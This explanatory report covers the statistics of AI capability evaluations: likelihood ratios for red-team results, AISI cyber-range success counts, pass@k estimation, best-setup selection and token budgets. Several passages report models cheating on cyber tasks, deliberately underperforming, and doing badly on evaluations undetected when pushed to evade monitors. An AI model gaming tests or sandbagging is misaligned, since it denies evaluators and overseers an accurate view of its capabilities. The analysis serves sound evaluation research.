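An upper bound shows which success rates remain possible, but not how much a result with no successes should change someone's opinion of a model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds.

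Kaur's main example uses 520 harmful requests. The dangerous model produces harmful output at some rate, and the acceptable model does so half as often. The table shows how seeing no harmful outputs, or exactly one, changes the odds that the tested model is the dangerous one. The row for 0.2% applies the same formula to a rate that Kaur does not tabulate.

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | After no harmful outputs | After one harmful output |
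|---|---|---|
| 1% | Odds fall 13.7-fold | Odds fall 6.8-fold |
| 0.5% | Odds fall 3.7-fold | Odds fall 1.8-fold |
| 0.2% | Odds fall 1.7-fold | Odds rise 1.2-fold |
| 0.1% | Odds fall 1.3-fold | Odds rise 1.5-fold |
| 0.01% | Odds fall 1.03-fold | Odds rise 1.9-fold |

Finding no harmful outputs is strong evidence when a dangerous model would be expected to produce several. At a 1% rate, a dangerous model would average about five in 520 requests, so finding none would be surprising. At a 0.01% rate, even a dangerous model would probably produce none. Finding none and finding a single harmful output are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%, and below that rate the single harmful output is stronger evidence.

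Kaur correctly concludes that above this crossing point, a result with no harmful outputs outweighs a result with one, but this is easy to misread. Above about 0.27%, a single harmful output is itself evidence that the model is acceptable, because a dangerous model would have produced more. A result with no harmful outputs outweighs evidence of danger only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

With ten attempts, the corresponding range is about 7% to 14%. Suppose a dangerous model would complete a task 5% of the time and an acceptable one 2.5% of the time, and an evaluator considers the two equally likely. Ten failures would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 44%. One success and nine failures would raise it to 61%.

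These ratios concern how often a model causes harm, not whether it can do so at all. Kaur warns against mixing the two questions, because that could make an observed harm look 18 times as informative as the absence of harm, when the proper ratio is 1.7.

The strength of evidence needed to release a model depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds are even, a run with no harmful responses must lower the odds of danger 100-fold to justify release. In Kaur's comparison, this takes 915 requests at a 1% harm rate, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. For the rarest harms, Kaur argues that evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

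All these counts require independent trials. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. If an evaluator runs 300 attempts as ten variations on each of 30 scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the attempts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. The upper bound after 300 failures would then be roughly 1.9% instead of 1%.

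With skilled elicitation, a much smaller number of failures, with no successes, can be informative. Kaur gives the hypothetical case of a testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. Measuring the success rate against dangerous models requires a reference model known to have the capability. The measured rate would still overstate the chance of success against a model that recognizes the evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

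## The UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack simulations: comparing models on ten attempts

Google DeepMind's agents failed every run in 2024. By 2026, the best models were completing much longer simulated cyberattacks in some attempts and failing in others, and evaluators wanted to know which model was better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually gives each model ten attempts, which is enough to show that a model can complete an attack but rarely enough to rank two models that can both complete it.

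### The simulated networks and the results so far

AISI's simulations, called cyber ranges, are networks of computers with weaknesses for a model to find and exploit. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A run on either range ends if the model uses 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text it reads and writes) without finishing.

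In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in its development) completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

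More models have since succeeded. In August, an updated joint assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI (CAISI, 2026) listed four publicly released closed-weight models that had completed The Last Ones. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed it once in ten attempts.

AISI has also built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one in every completed run.

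| Model | Range | Completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Best result by August 2026 | The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
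| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

### Did the newer checkpoint improve?

Journalists treated the rise from three to six as a clear advance. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* compared the new result with the earlier version's "only 3 out of 10" and gave no interval for either. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities". AISI encouraged this reading by citing the checkpoint as evidence that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model.

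Chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). An approximate 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 60. The newer checkpoint's lead over GPT-5.5 has the same p-value because the counts are identical.

Two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If the newer checkpoint had succeeded nine times, its interval would have run from 55% to almost 100%, overlapping the earlier version's, but the p-value would have been 0.02. With eight successes, the p-value would have been 0.07. A model would therefore need at least nine successes in ten attempts to improve significantly on a model with three.

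A test this demanding has little power. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts per version would show a significant difference only about one time in eight. For 80% power, AISI would need nearly 50 attempts per version. The computing cost would not be prohibitive. AISI put the price of a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so the 80 or so further runs needed would cost about $6,800, or $34,000 at the price The Decoder mentioned for Mythos Preview, which is five times as high.

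The two versions can also be compared on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never completed. If the earlier version also had ten attempts there, an exact test that combines the two ranges gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. The newer version is probably better, but the doubling of the success rate on The Last Ones is a poor estimate of how much better.

Ten attempts can be enough to distinguish models whose success rates are far apart. Kimi K3's one success differs significantly from seven successes (p ≈ 0.02), but not quite from six (p ≈ 0.06). The difference between its result and the two leading results combined, 13 successes in 20 attempts, has a p-value of about 0.007. CAISI therefore had good reason to place Kimi K3 well below the leading American models.

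### What the first complete run established

Mythos Preview's first complete run showed that the model could carry out the whole attack, because no model could get through 32 dependent steps by guessing. This conclusion would have been just as sound if the other nine attempts had failed. From the April result, AISI concluded that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. AISI and CAISI drew the same conclusion about Kimi K3 from one success in ten attempts.

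This is a rule-in claim about a simulation with no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Being the first to succeed also doesn't show that a model is the best. A model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a somewhat weaker model can easily succeed before a stronger one that AISI tests later or less often.

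Small changes in a model's reliability at each step can produce large changes in how often it finishes. The completion rate is the product of the success rates for the steps, as in the milestone method, so a 30% completion rate over 32 steps corresponds to a typical success rate of 96.3% per step, and a 60% completion rate to 98.4%. If the newer checkpoint really does finish twice as often, it may be only about two percentage points more reliable at each step. A modest general improvement could therefore produce the same number of completed runs as a new ability at one difficult step.

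### What the average number of steps adds

AISI also reports how many steps a model completes on average. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none of ten, a difference with a p-value of 0.21. Step counts provide more information than counts of completed runs because they also use the failed attempts.

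The uncertainty in each model's average depends on how widely its attempts varied. AISI published averages and ranges but not standard deviations, though a minimum can be calculated for Mythos Preview. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Even if all seven had stopped at the same step, the standard deviation would be about 7 steps, and the 95% interval for the average of 22 would extend at least 5 steps either side. If Opus 4.6's runs varied by the same minimum amount, the six-step difference between the two models' averages would have a p-value of about 0.07.

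The 320 steps in ten runs are not independent trials, for the same reason as the 22 steps in the laboratory study of novices. Steps also vary in difficulty. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Raising a model's average from 11 to 12 could therefore be much harder than raising it from 10 to 11.

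Recording where each run stops can prevent a wrong conclusion. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so it had little opportunity to attack the industrial equipment. Someone who saw only the failures might have concluded that the model could not attack industrial systems, which the runs never tested. Even when the steps are recorded, AISI notes that a stall does not show whether a model lacked the technical skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

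### A chart with uneven numbers of runs

The April results came with a chart that has one line per model, showing the average number of steps completed as token use rises. A shaded band around each line runs from the worst attempt to the best. The lines look alike, but AISI's caption gives very different numbers of runs behind them:

| Models | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
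|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | 0 |

AISI marked the change with a dashed line at 10 million tokens. At that line, the number of runs for three of the models falls from 15 to five, which increases the standard error of the average by about 70%. Most of the progress on long attacks occurs beyond the line, so the chart is least precise about the older models where their performance matters most.

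A drop in the number of runs can also bias the average, depending on how the evaluator picks the longer runs. Suppose that at 10 million tokens, five of 15 runs have reached step 15 and the other ten have reached step 9, for an average of 11. If the evaluator extends only the five leading runs, the plotted average jumps from 11 to 15 although the model has made no progress. If the evaluator picks five at random, or starts five new runs with the larger budget, the average is noisier but unbiased. AISI's April post did not explain how it chose the longer runs.

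The shaded band runs from the worst attempt to the best, so an additional run can widen it but never narrow it. Readers can easily mistake it for an error bar, but a confidence interval for the average tends to shrink as runs are added. The table gives both widths, in standard deviations, for results that follow a bell curve.

| Runs | Expected width from worst to best | Typical width of the 95% interval for the average |
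|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The bands tend to widen with more runs, so a reader who took them for error bars would think that AISI knew least about the models it had run most often. Where a model's runs fall from 15 to five, its band should narrow by about a third, even though the average becomes less certain. The band is useful for judging where another run of the same model might fall. If the runs are independent, the chance that the next run falls outside the band from the first n runs is at most 2/(n + 1), which is one in three after five runs and one in eight after 15.

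By July, AISI was averaging ten runs per model in the corresponding chart, which made the bands comparable. The bands still ran from minimum to maximum. AISI labeled a few lines as a model's "best attempt", so readers still have to check which lines are averages.

Even with equal numbers of runs, a comparison would be unfair if the token budgets differed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used AISI's range data, with five runs per model, and six other benchmarks. They found that newer models often gain more from large budgets, so a small-budget test can understate the difference between generations. They recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget might have turned some of its seven failures into successes.

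### Cyber time horizons and the doubling time

Each range is a single task, so ten runs on it provide no information about how a model would do on a different network. AISI measures the wider trend with a large set of shorter tasks, each requiring the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

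A model's success rate tends to fall as tasks get longer. Its time horizon is the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to a stated level, here 80%. AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-time break or the start of a faster trend.

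AISI describes the change in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration, but new data can also change the estimate when the trend itself has not changed. Over 15 months, a doubling time of 8 months gives 3.7-fold growth and one of 4.7 months gives 9-fold growth. An error of about 2.5-fold in the measured growth between the first models and the last could therefore explain the whole revision. An error of that size is possible because the estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, few of which have human timings. An easier or harder set of six could have changed the latest horizons considerably.

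AISI recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model drives the trend, but the range is much narrower than a confidence interval would be, because each recalculation reuses almost all the same data. For a simple average of ten values, the standard error is nearly three times the standard deviation of the ten leave-one-out averages. The check also can't detect an error that affects all the models, such as a wrong estimate of how long people need for the hardest tasks.

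METR's results on a separate set of software tasks provide better support, implying a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI and METR used different tasks and somewhat different models, so their results are unlikely to share errors caused by particular tasks. Both sets of results are stronger evidence of rapid growth than of any exact doubling time.

### What the bootstrap can't capture

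AISI calculates error bars for each model's horizon with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. AISI draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, it then draws runs in the same way. It calculates the horizon from the resampled data and repeats the process 1,000 times. The error bar covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

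Resampling tasks as well as runs is the right choice. Five runs on one task are much less informative than single runs on five tasks, and a bootstrap that treated all runs as unrelated would produce error bars that were too narrow. (Hierarchical models deal with the same structure in another way.)

The bootstrap breaks down when a model solves nearly everything, because a resample can contain only results that are already in the data. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so every resample of those tasks also shows perfect success, and a bootstrap interval for the model's success rate on them would run from 100% to 100%. For milestone tests with no successes, the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

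An exact calculation, by contrast, shows that if the six tasks were a random sample of long tasks and the model solved all six, it might still be able to solve as few as 54% of such tasks. This is far below the 80% that defines the horizon. More runs on the same six tasks would not raise that figure, because the uncertainty is about the tasks that AISI did not include.

GPT-5.5's estimated horizon can depend heavily on one task. Within the token limit, the model solved five of the six long tasks every time but was less reliable on the sixth. Any given task is missing from about 37% of resamples, and when the sixth is missing, GPT-5.5 has a perfect record on long tasks. Those resamples contain little evidence of where its success rate would start to fall, so the estimated horizon can become very long.

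This is why the upper error bars for both models are so large, as AISI acknowledges. But the error bars leave out errors that are the same in every resample, including any errors in the human completion times or in the assumed relationship between task length and success. They also apply only under the 2.5-million-token limit, which AISI keeps partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt.

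### Success in every run

AISI needed harder tests, so it spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps. The range has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no planted route to the goal. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. A small sample is enough to detect a difference this large. Even if Sol had made only two attempts and failed both, the difference between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would have a p-value of 0.011.

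GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run is missing because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out a run for that reason is reasonable, but slower runs have more time to hit technical faults, so the runs that finish may be slightly more successful than average. Counting the missing run as a failure would change the interval from 72–100% to 62–99.8%, which still indicates a high success rate.

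A setup error is a more serious concern than the missing run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lower limit of 74% for that model therefore applies to the cyber range as AISI ran it, and the success rate might be lower on a correctly configured range. AISI still judged that the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

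Neither Astra model failed a completed run of Zero Energy, so success rates can't show which is better at it. Their solution times are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline was the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, about a third of the median, and further runs by AISI can lower the fastest time but not raise it.

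## Capture-the-flag scores in developers' reports: counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds

Each of AISI's ranges is one long attack, and AISI reports how many attempts completed it. Developers' reports rely more on large sets of shorter hacking tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or server to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, which proves that the attack worked. Models often get several attempts at each challenge. If one attempt out of five succeeds, the developer can average the attempts and score the challenge 20%, or count any success as a solve and score it 100%.

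### How reports from 2026 count attempts

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models uses both approaches. On CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, OpenAI averaged three attempts per challenge. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, it gave credit for any milestone reached in at least one of five attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a more generous rule for ExploitBench and adds a new test, SRE-Bench, in which models analyze programs without seeing their source code.

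Outside testers have their own scoring rules. McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's data from 71 capture-the-flag challenges. The security company Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, described its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Evaluation | Attempts per challenge | How the score is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (OpenAI, July) | 3 | Average |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI, July) | 5 | Share of 16 milestones reached in any attempt |
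| ExploitBench (OpenAI, September) | 5 | The same, but 100% if any attempt reaches the final goal |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI, September) | 4 | Average, and solved at least once |
| AISI's challenges (McFadyen and colleagues) | 5 | Average, and solved at least twice |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Not stated | Average, and solved at least once |

Suppose one attempt at an ExploitBench challenge reaches the final goal, but the five attempts together demonstrate only 14 of the 16 milestones. The score would be 87.5% under the July rule and 100% under the September rule. OpenAI disclosed the change and said that, together with new infrastructure, it slightly raised scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% under the new rule, but a model that succeeds once in five attempts would get the same score as one that succeeds every time.

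GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's main set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges, but the text of the July card doesn't give the number of attempts. The score can't be the share of the 63 challenges solved, because solving 61 would give 96.8% and solving 60 would give 95.2%. OpenAI must have averaged repeated attempts or left some challenges out.

The same model can have different scores in different reports. AISI's average for GPT-5.5 on expert-level challenges was 71.4% according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but 85.0% in OpenAI's July card. The card doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a different set of challenges or a larger token budget. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on Irregular's FrontierCyber test in July and 34 of 226 on a different version in September.

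### Pass@k for a single challenge

As in the milestone tests, a model with a success rate of p fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10) and a 92% chance in 50 (pass@50). A score therefore means little unless the developer also gives the number of attempts. OpenAI's capture-the-flag results rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. Either better models or a change in scoring can produce a rise like that. If a model had a 27% success rate on every challenge, counting any success in five attempts would raise its score to 79%.

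Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula. With three successes in ten attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this method gives answers that are too low on average. For c successes in n attempts, they proposed

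pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

The two answers differ because the simple formula treats every attempt as having a 70% chance of failure. If someone picks five of the ten recorded attempts, each failure picked lowers the share of failures among the rest. The chance of picking only failures is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or one in 12.

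The second calculation is the right one because it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value. Any five of the recorded attempts are a sample of five independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)⁵, so the share of the 252 possible samples in which all five fail also averages (1 − p)⁵. The simple formula is biased because pass@k rises more and more slowly as p increases, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. If the true success rate is 30%, the true pass@5 is 83%. Over many evaluations of ten attempts each, the second calculation averages 83% and the simple formula 76%.

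An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Mythos Preview's first result was three successes in ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval for pass@5 of 29% to 99.5%.

The estimator is least precise when k equals n. It then gives 100% after any success and 0% after none, which is the "solved at least once" rule. Averaging over many challenges reduces the noise, but a good estimate of pass@5 for one challenge requires many more than five attempts. With no successes, the estimate is 0% for every k, although ten failures are compatible with a pass@5 as high as 78%.

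### Why evaluators should calculate pass@k before averaging

Suppose a test has two challenges, and a model always solves one and never solves the other. Its average success rate is 50%, and its pass@4 is also 50%, because extra attempts change nothing. Putting the average into the formula gives 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Averaging first can only overstate pass@k, and the error grows as the challenges become more unequal in difficulty.

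The error can be large on a real test. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The formula gives a pass@4 of 96% from this score, but OpenAI reports 68.7%. Both reported scores would fit if, for example, Sol always solved 41% of the tasks, had a 50% chance per attempt on another 29% and never solved the rest. In that case, even unlimited attempts would raise the score only to about 71%.

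OpenAI's pass@4 score of 68.7% makes sense only if OpenAI counted a task as solved when any of four attempts at it succeeded. Its description of pass@4 as "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials" could also mean that it ran the whole benchmark four times and reported the best total. But chance would move a total over 262 tasks by only about three percentage points, so the best of four runs would be about 59%.

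The number of challenges solved at least once can also move in the opposite direction from the average. Of Irregular's 22 short "Atomic" challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 at least once in the July results, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20 in September. But in Irregular's September comparison of the two models, Astra's average was higher than Sol's in two categories (100% against 94%, and 100% against 85%) and about the same in the third (52% against 51%).

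Astra's two unsolved challenges must both be in the third category, because it never failed in the others. The drop from 22 to 20 is hard to interpret because Irregular doesn't state how many attempts it allowed. Sol may have had more attempts in July, or it may have been lucky on hard challenges.

### Choosing the best setup

A developer may also try several prompts or agent setups and report the best score. This is part of elicitation, but it differs from taking the best of several attempts. An attacker can retry a challenge and benefit from any success, whereas a score that a setup achieved by chance in the developer's test will not carry over to new attempts.

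Suppose an evaluator tries ten setups on 20 tasks, with one attempt per task, and every setup has a true success rate of 50%. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 67%. The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of setups and tasks.

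| Setups tried | 20 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 52% |
| 5 | 63% | 54% |
| 10 | 67% | 55% |
| 50 | 75% | 58% |

The remedy is to choose the setup using one group of trials, run it again in new trials and report only the second result. In this example, the second score would average 50%. Repeating the same tasks removes the bias from choosing a setup that got lucky, but doesn't show whether the evaluator tailored the prompt to those tasks. Using new tasks would do both.

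A small test also makes it hard to find the best setup. If one of the ten setups had a true success rate of 60% and the others 50%, the better setup would get the top score about 31% of the time with 20 tasks and nearly 90% of the time with 200. An evaluator who runs too few trials can therefore publish a score that is too high for the chosen setup and still miss a better one.

An attacker could try all ten setups against the same target. If each had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. An evaluator who cares about this threat should report that figure as a pass@10. Neither 99.9% nor 67% is the success rate of any single setup.

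Selecting the highest score does less harm when the conclusion is that a model falls below a threshold, because it makes that conclusion harder to reach. In one biology test that OpenAI ran, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse requests scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which was still well below its provisional threshold of 0.60.

OpenAI chose its 63 capture-the-flag challenges because an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. Some may have looked hard only because that model was unlucky, so it would probably score somewhat higher on a second run. Comparing a newer model's scores with the older model's original ones would therefore overstate the improvement.

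### When one success is enough

The case for pass@k is that an attacker may need only one success. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity depends on whether a model *can* develop working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, and doesn't specify a success rate. In tests supervised by OpenAI's experts, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some protections, and needed another 12 hours for the official release. The attack would have been just as serious if many other attempts had failed.

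But an attacker also needs to recognize a success. This is easy in capture-the-flag tests, where the flag proves it, and often easy in real attacks, where the attacker either gains access or doesn't. It is harder in other fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers and counted any correct submission as a success. Solve rates rose by 25 percentage points after the first submission when the models were told whether each answer was correct, compared with nine points when they weren't.

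The evaluator must also recognize successes correctly. If a scoring program wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, a model that can't solve a challenge will appear to solve it in 18% of evaluations with ten attempts. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of its runs on cyber tasks. At that rate, if runs are independent, nearly half of all sets of five would include at least one attempt to cheat, so an evaluator who counts any success needs to check for cheating especially carefully.

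On a separate set of software tasks, METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate as about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers its tasks unreliable at such lengths, but the comparison shows that the definition of success can matter more than the number of attempts.

Cost limits the number of attempts, though not always by much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on AISI's hardest range cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9. Even at the median cost of $168 per attempt, an attacker who succeeded once in 20 attempts would spend about $3,400 per success on average, which many criminals could afford.

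Detection may be a much tighter limit. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then end the attack. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table compares this with 100 attempts that nobody detects.

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts without detection | Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack |
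|---|---|---|
| 30% | Almost 100% | 68% |
| 5% | 99% | 21% |
| 1% | 63% | 5% |

If few attempts succeed, a high pass@100 is weak evidence that a model could successfully attack a well-defended network. AISI had no security team watching its hardest range, so its results don't show how often defenders would have caught the models.

Whether failed attempts put an attacker at risk depends on the kind of attack. OpenAI says it averages results on CVE-Bench partly because a consistent model could evade defenses that look for large numbers of attempts. This makes sense because the model has to probe a web application remotely. On ExploitBench, the model has its own copy of the vulnerable software. An attacker in the same position could fail many times in private and use only the exploit that works, so counting any success is more appropriate. Reporting both figures, as OpenAI does for SRE-Bench,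 lets readers choose the one that fits the threat.

### Missed capabilities and growing computing budgets

Too little elicitation can understate a model's capability, the opposite error from reporting the luckiest setup. A capable model may fail because it ran out of tokens, lacked a tool or refused to help. GPT-6 Astra scored 48% on an OpenAI test of biology troubleshooting, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute disabled cyber safeguards when it tested the two models so that it wouldn't mistake refusals for inability. Its scores therefore don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions.

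In their study of computing budgets, McFadyen and colleagues gave ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges and told them whether their answers were correct. All ten were still improving at the limit, so an evaluator who stopped earlier would have underestimated all of them.

However, the standard for "still improving" was low. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if, over the last doubling of the budget, its solve rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five attempts at each of 71 challenges, two more solved attempts out of 355 would meet this standard. The result shows that the budget was not quite large enough to find the models' limits, but not that doubling it again would reveal much more.

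On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had leveled off by the same standard, meaning that none of its five runs completed another step after 50 million tokens. Five runs are too few to show that the checkpoint had reached its limit.

Gains in other fields varied widely. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, by an average of 12 percentage points, or about one and a half more problems solved out of only 12 tested. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. A budget large enough for one kind of task may therefore be too small for another.

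The larger gains of newer models came from solving harder challenges and solving them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues counted a challenge as one a model could solve only if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky successes. This threshold is reasonable for comparing generations of models, but it would often miss a rare capability. A model with a 10% success rate has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice. In a capture-the-flag test with a sound scoring program, one success proves that the model can solve the challenge.

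Changes in budget also complicate comparisons between reports. In July, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, with time limits of two and six hours. In September, it removed the time limits and capped only the number of tokens. OpenAI plots success against tokens used, so readers can compare models at the same budget within each report. They can't assume that scores are comparable between the two reports.

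More attempts and larger budgets don't help if a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on evaluations without being detected. Mowshowitz (2026) worried about the same possibility in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, when the newer models' scores on some biology tests fell slightly. If a model deliberately fails every attempt at a challenge, its pass@k is zero for any k, and an evaluator who treats those failures as independent trials will wrongly conclude that the capability is absent.

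## Anthropic's system cards: one decision from many small tests

Developers consider more than capture-the-flag scores when they decide how to release a model. For biological weapons, Anthropic has run about ten kinds of test on each model and drawn one overall conclusion from them. Its uplift trials are the closest to the real threat, but they have had only 6 to 12 people in each group.

### The trials from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

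In 2025, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon, and ASL-4 safeguards if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. CB-1 and CB-2 later replaced these thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

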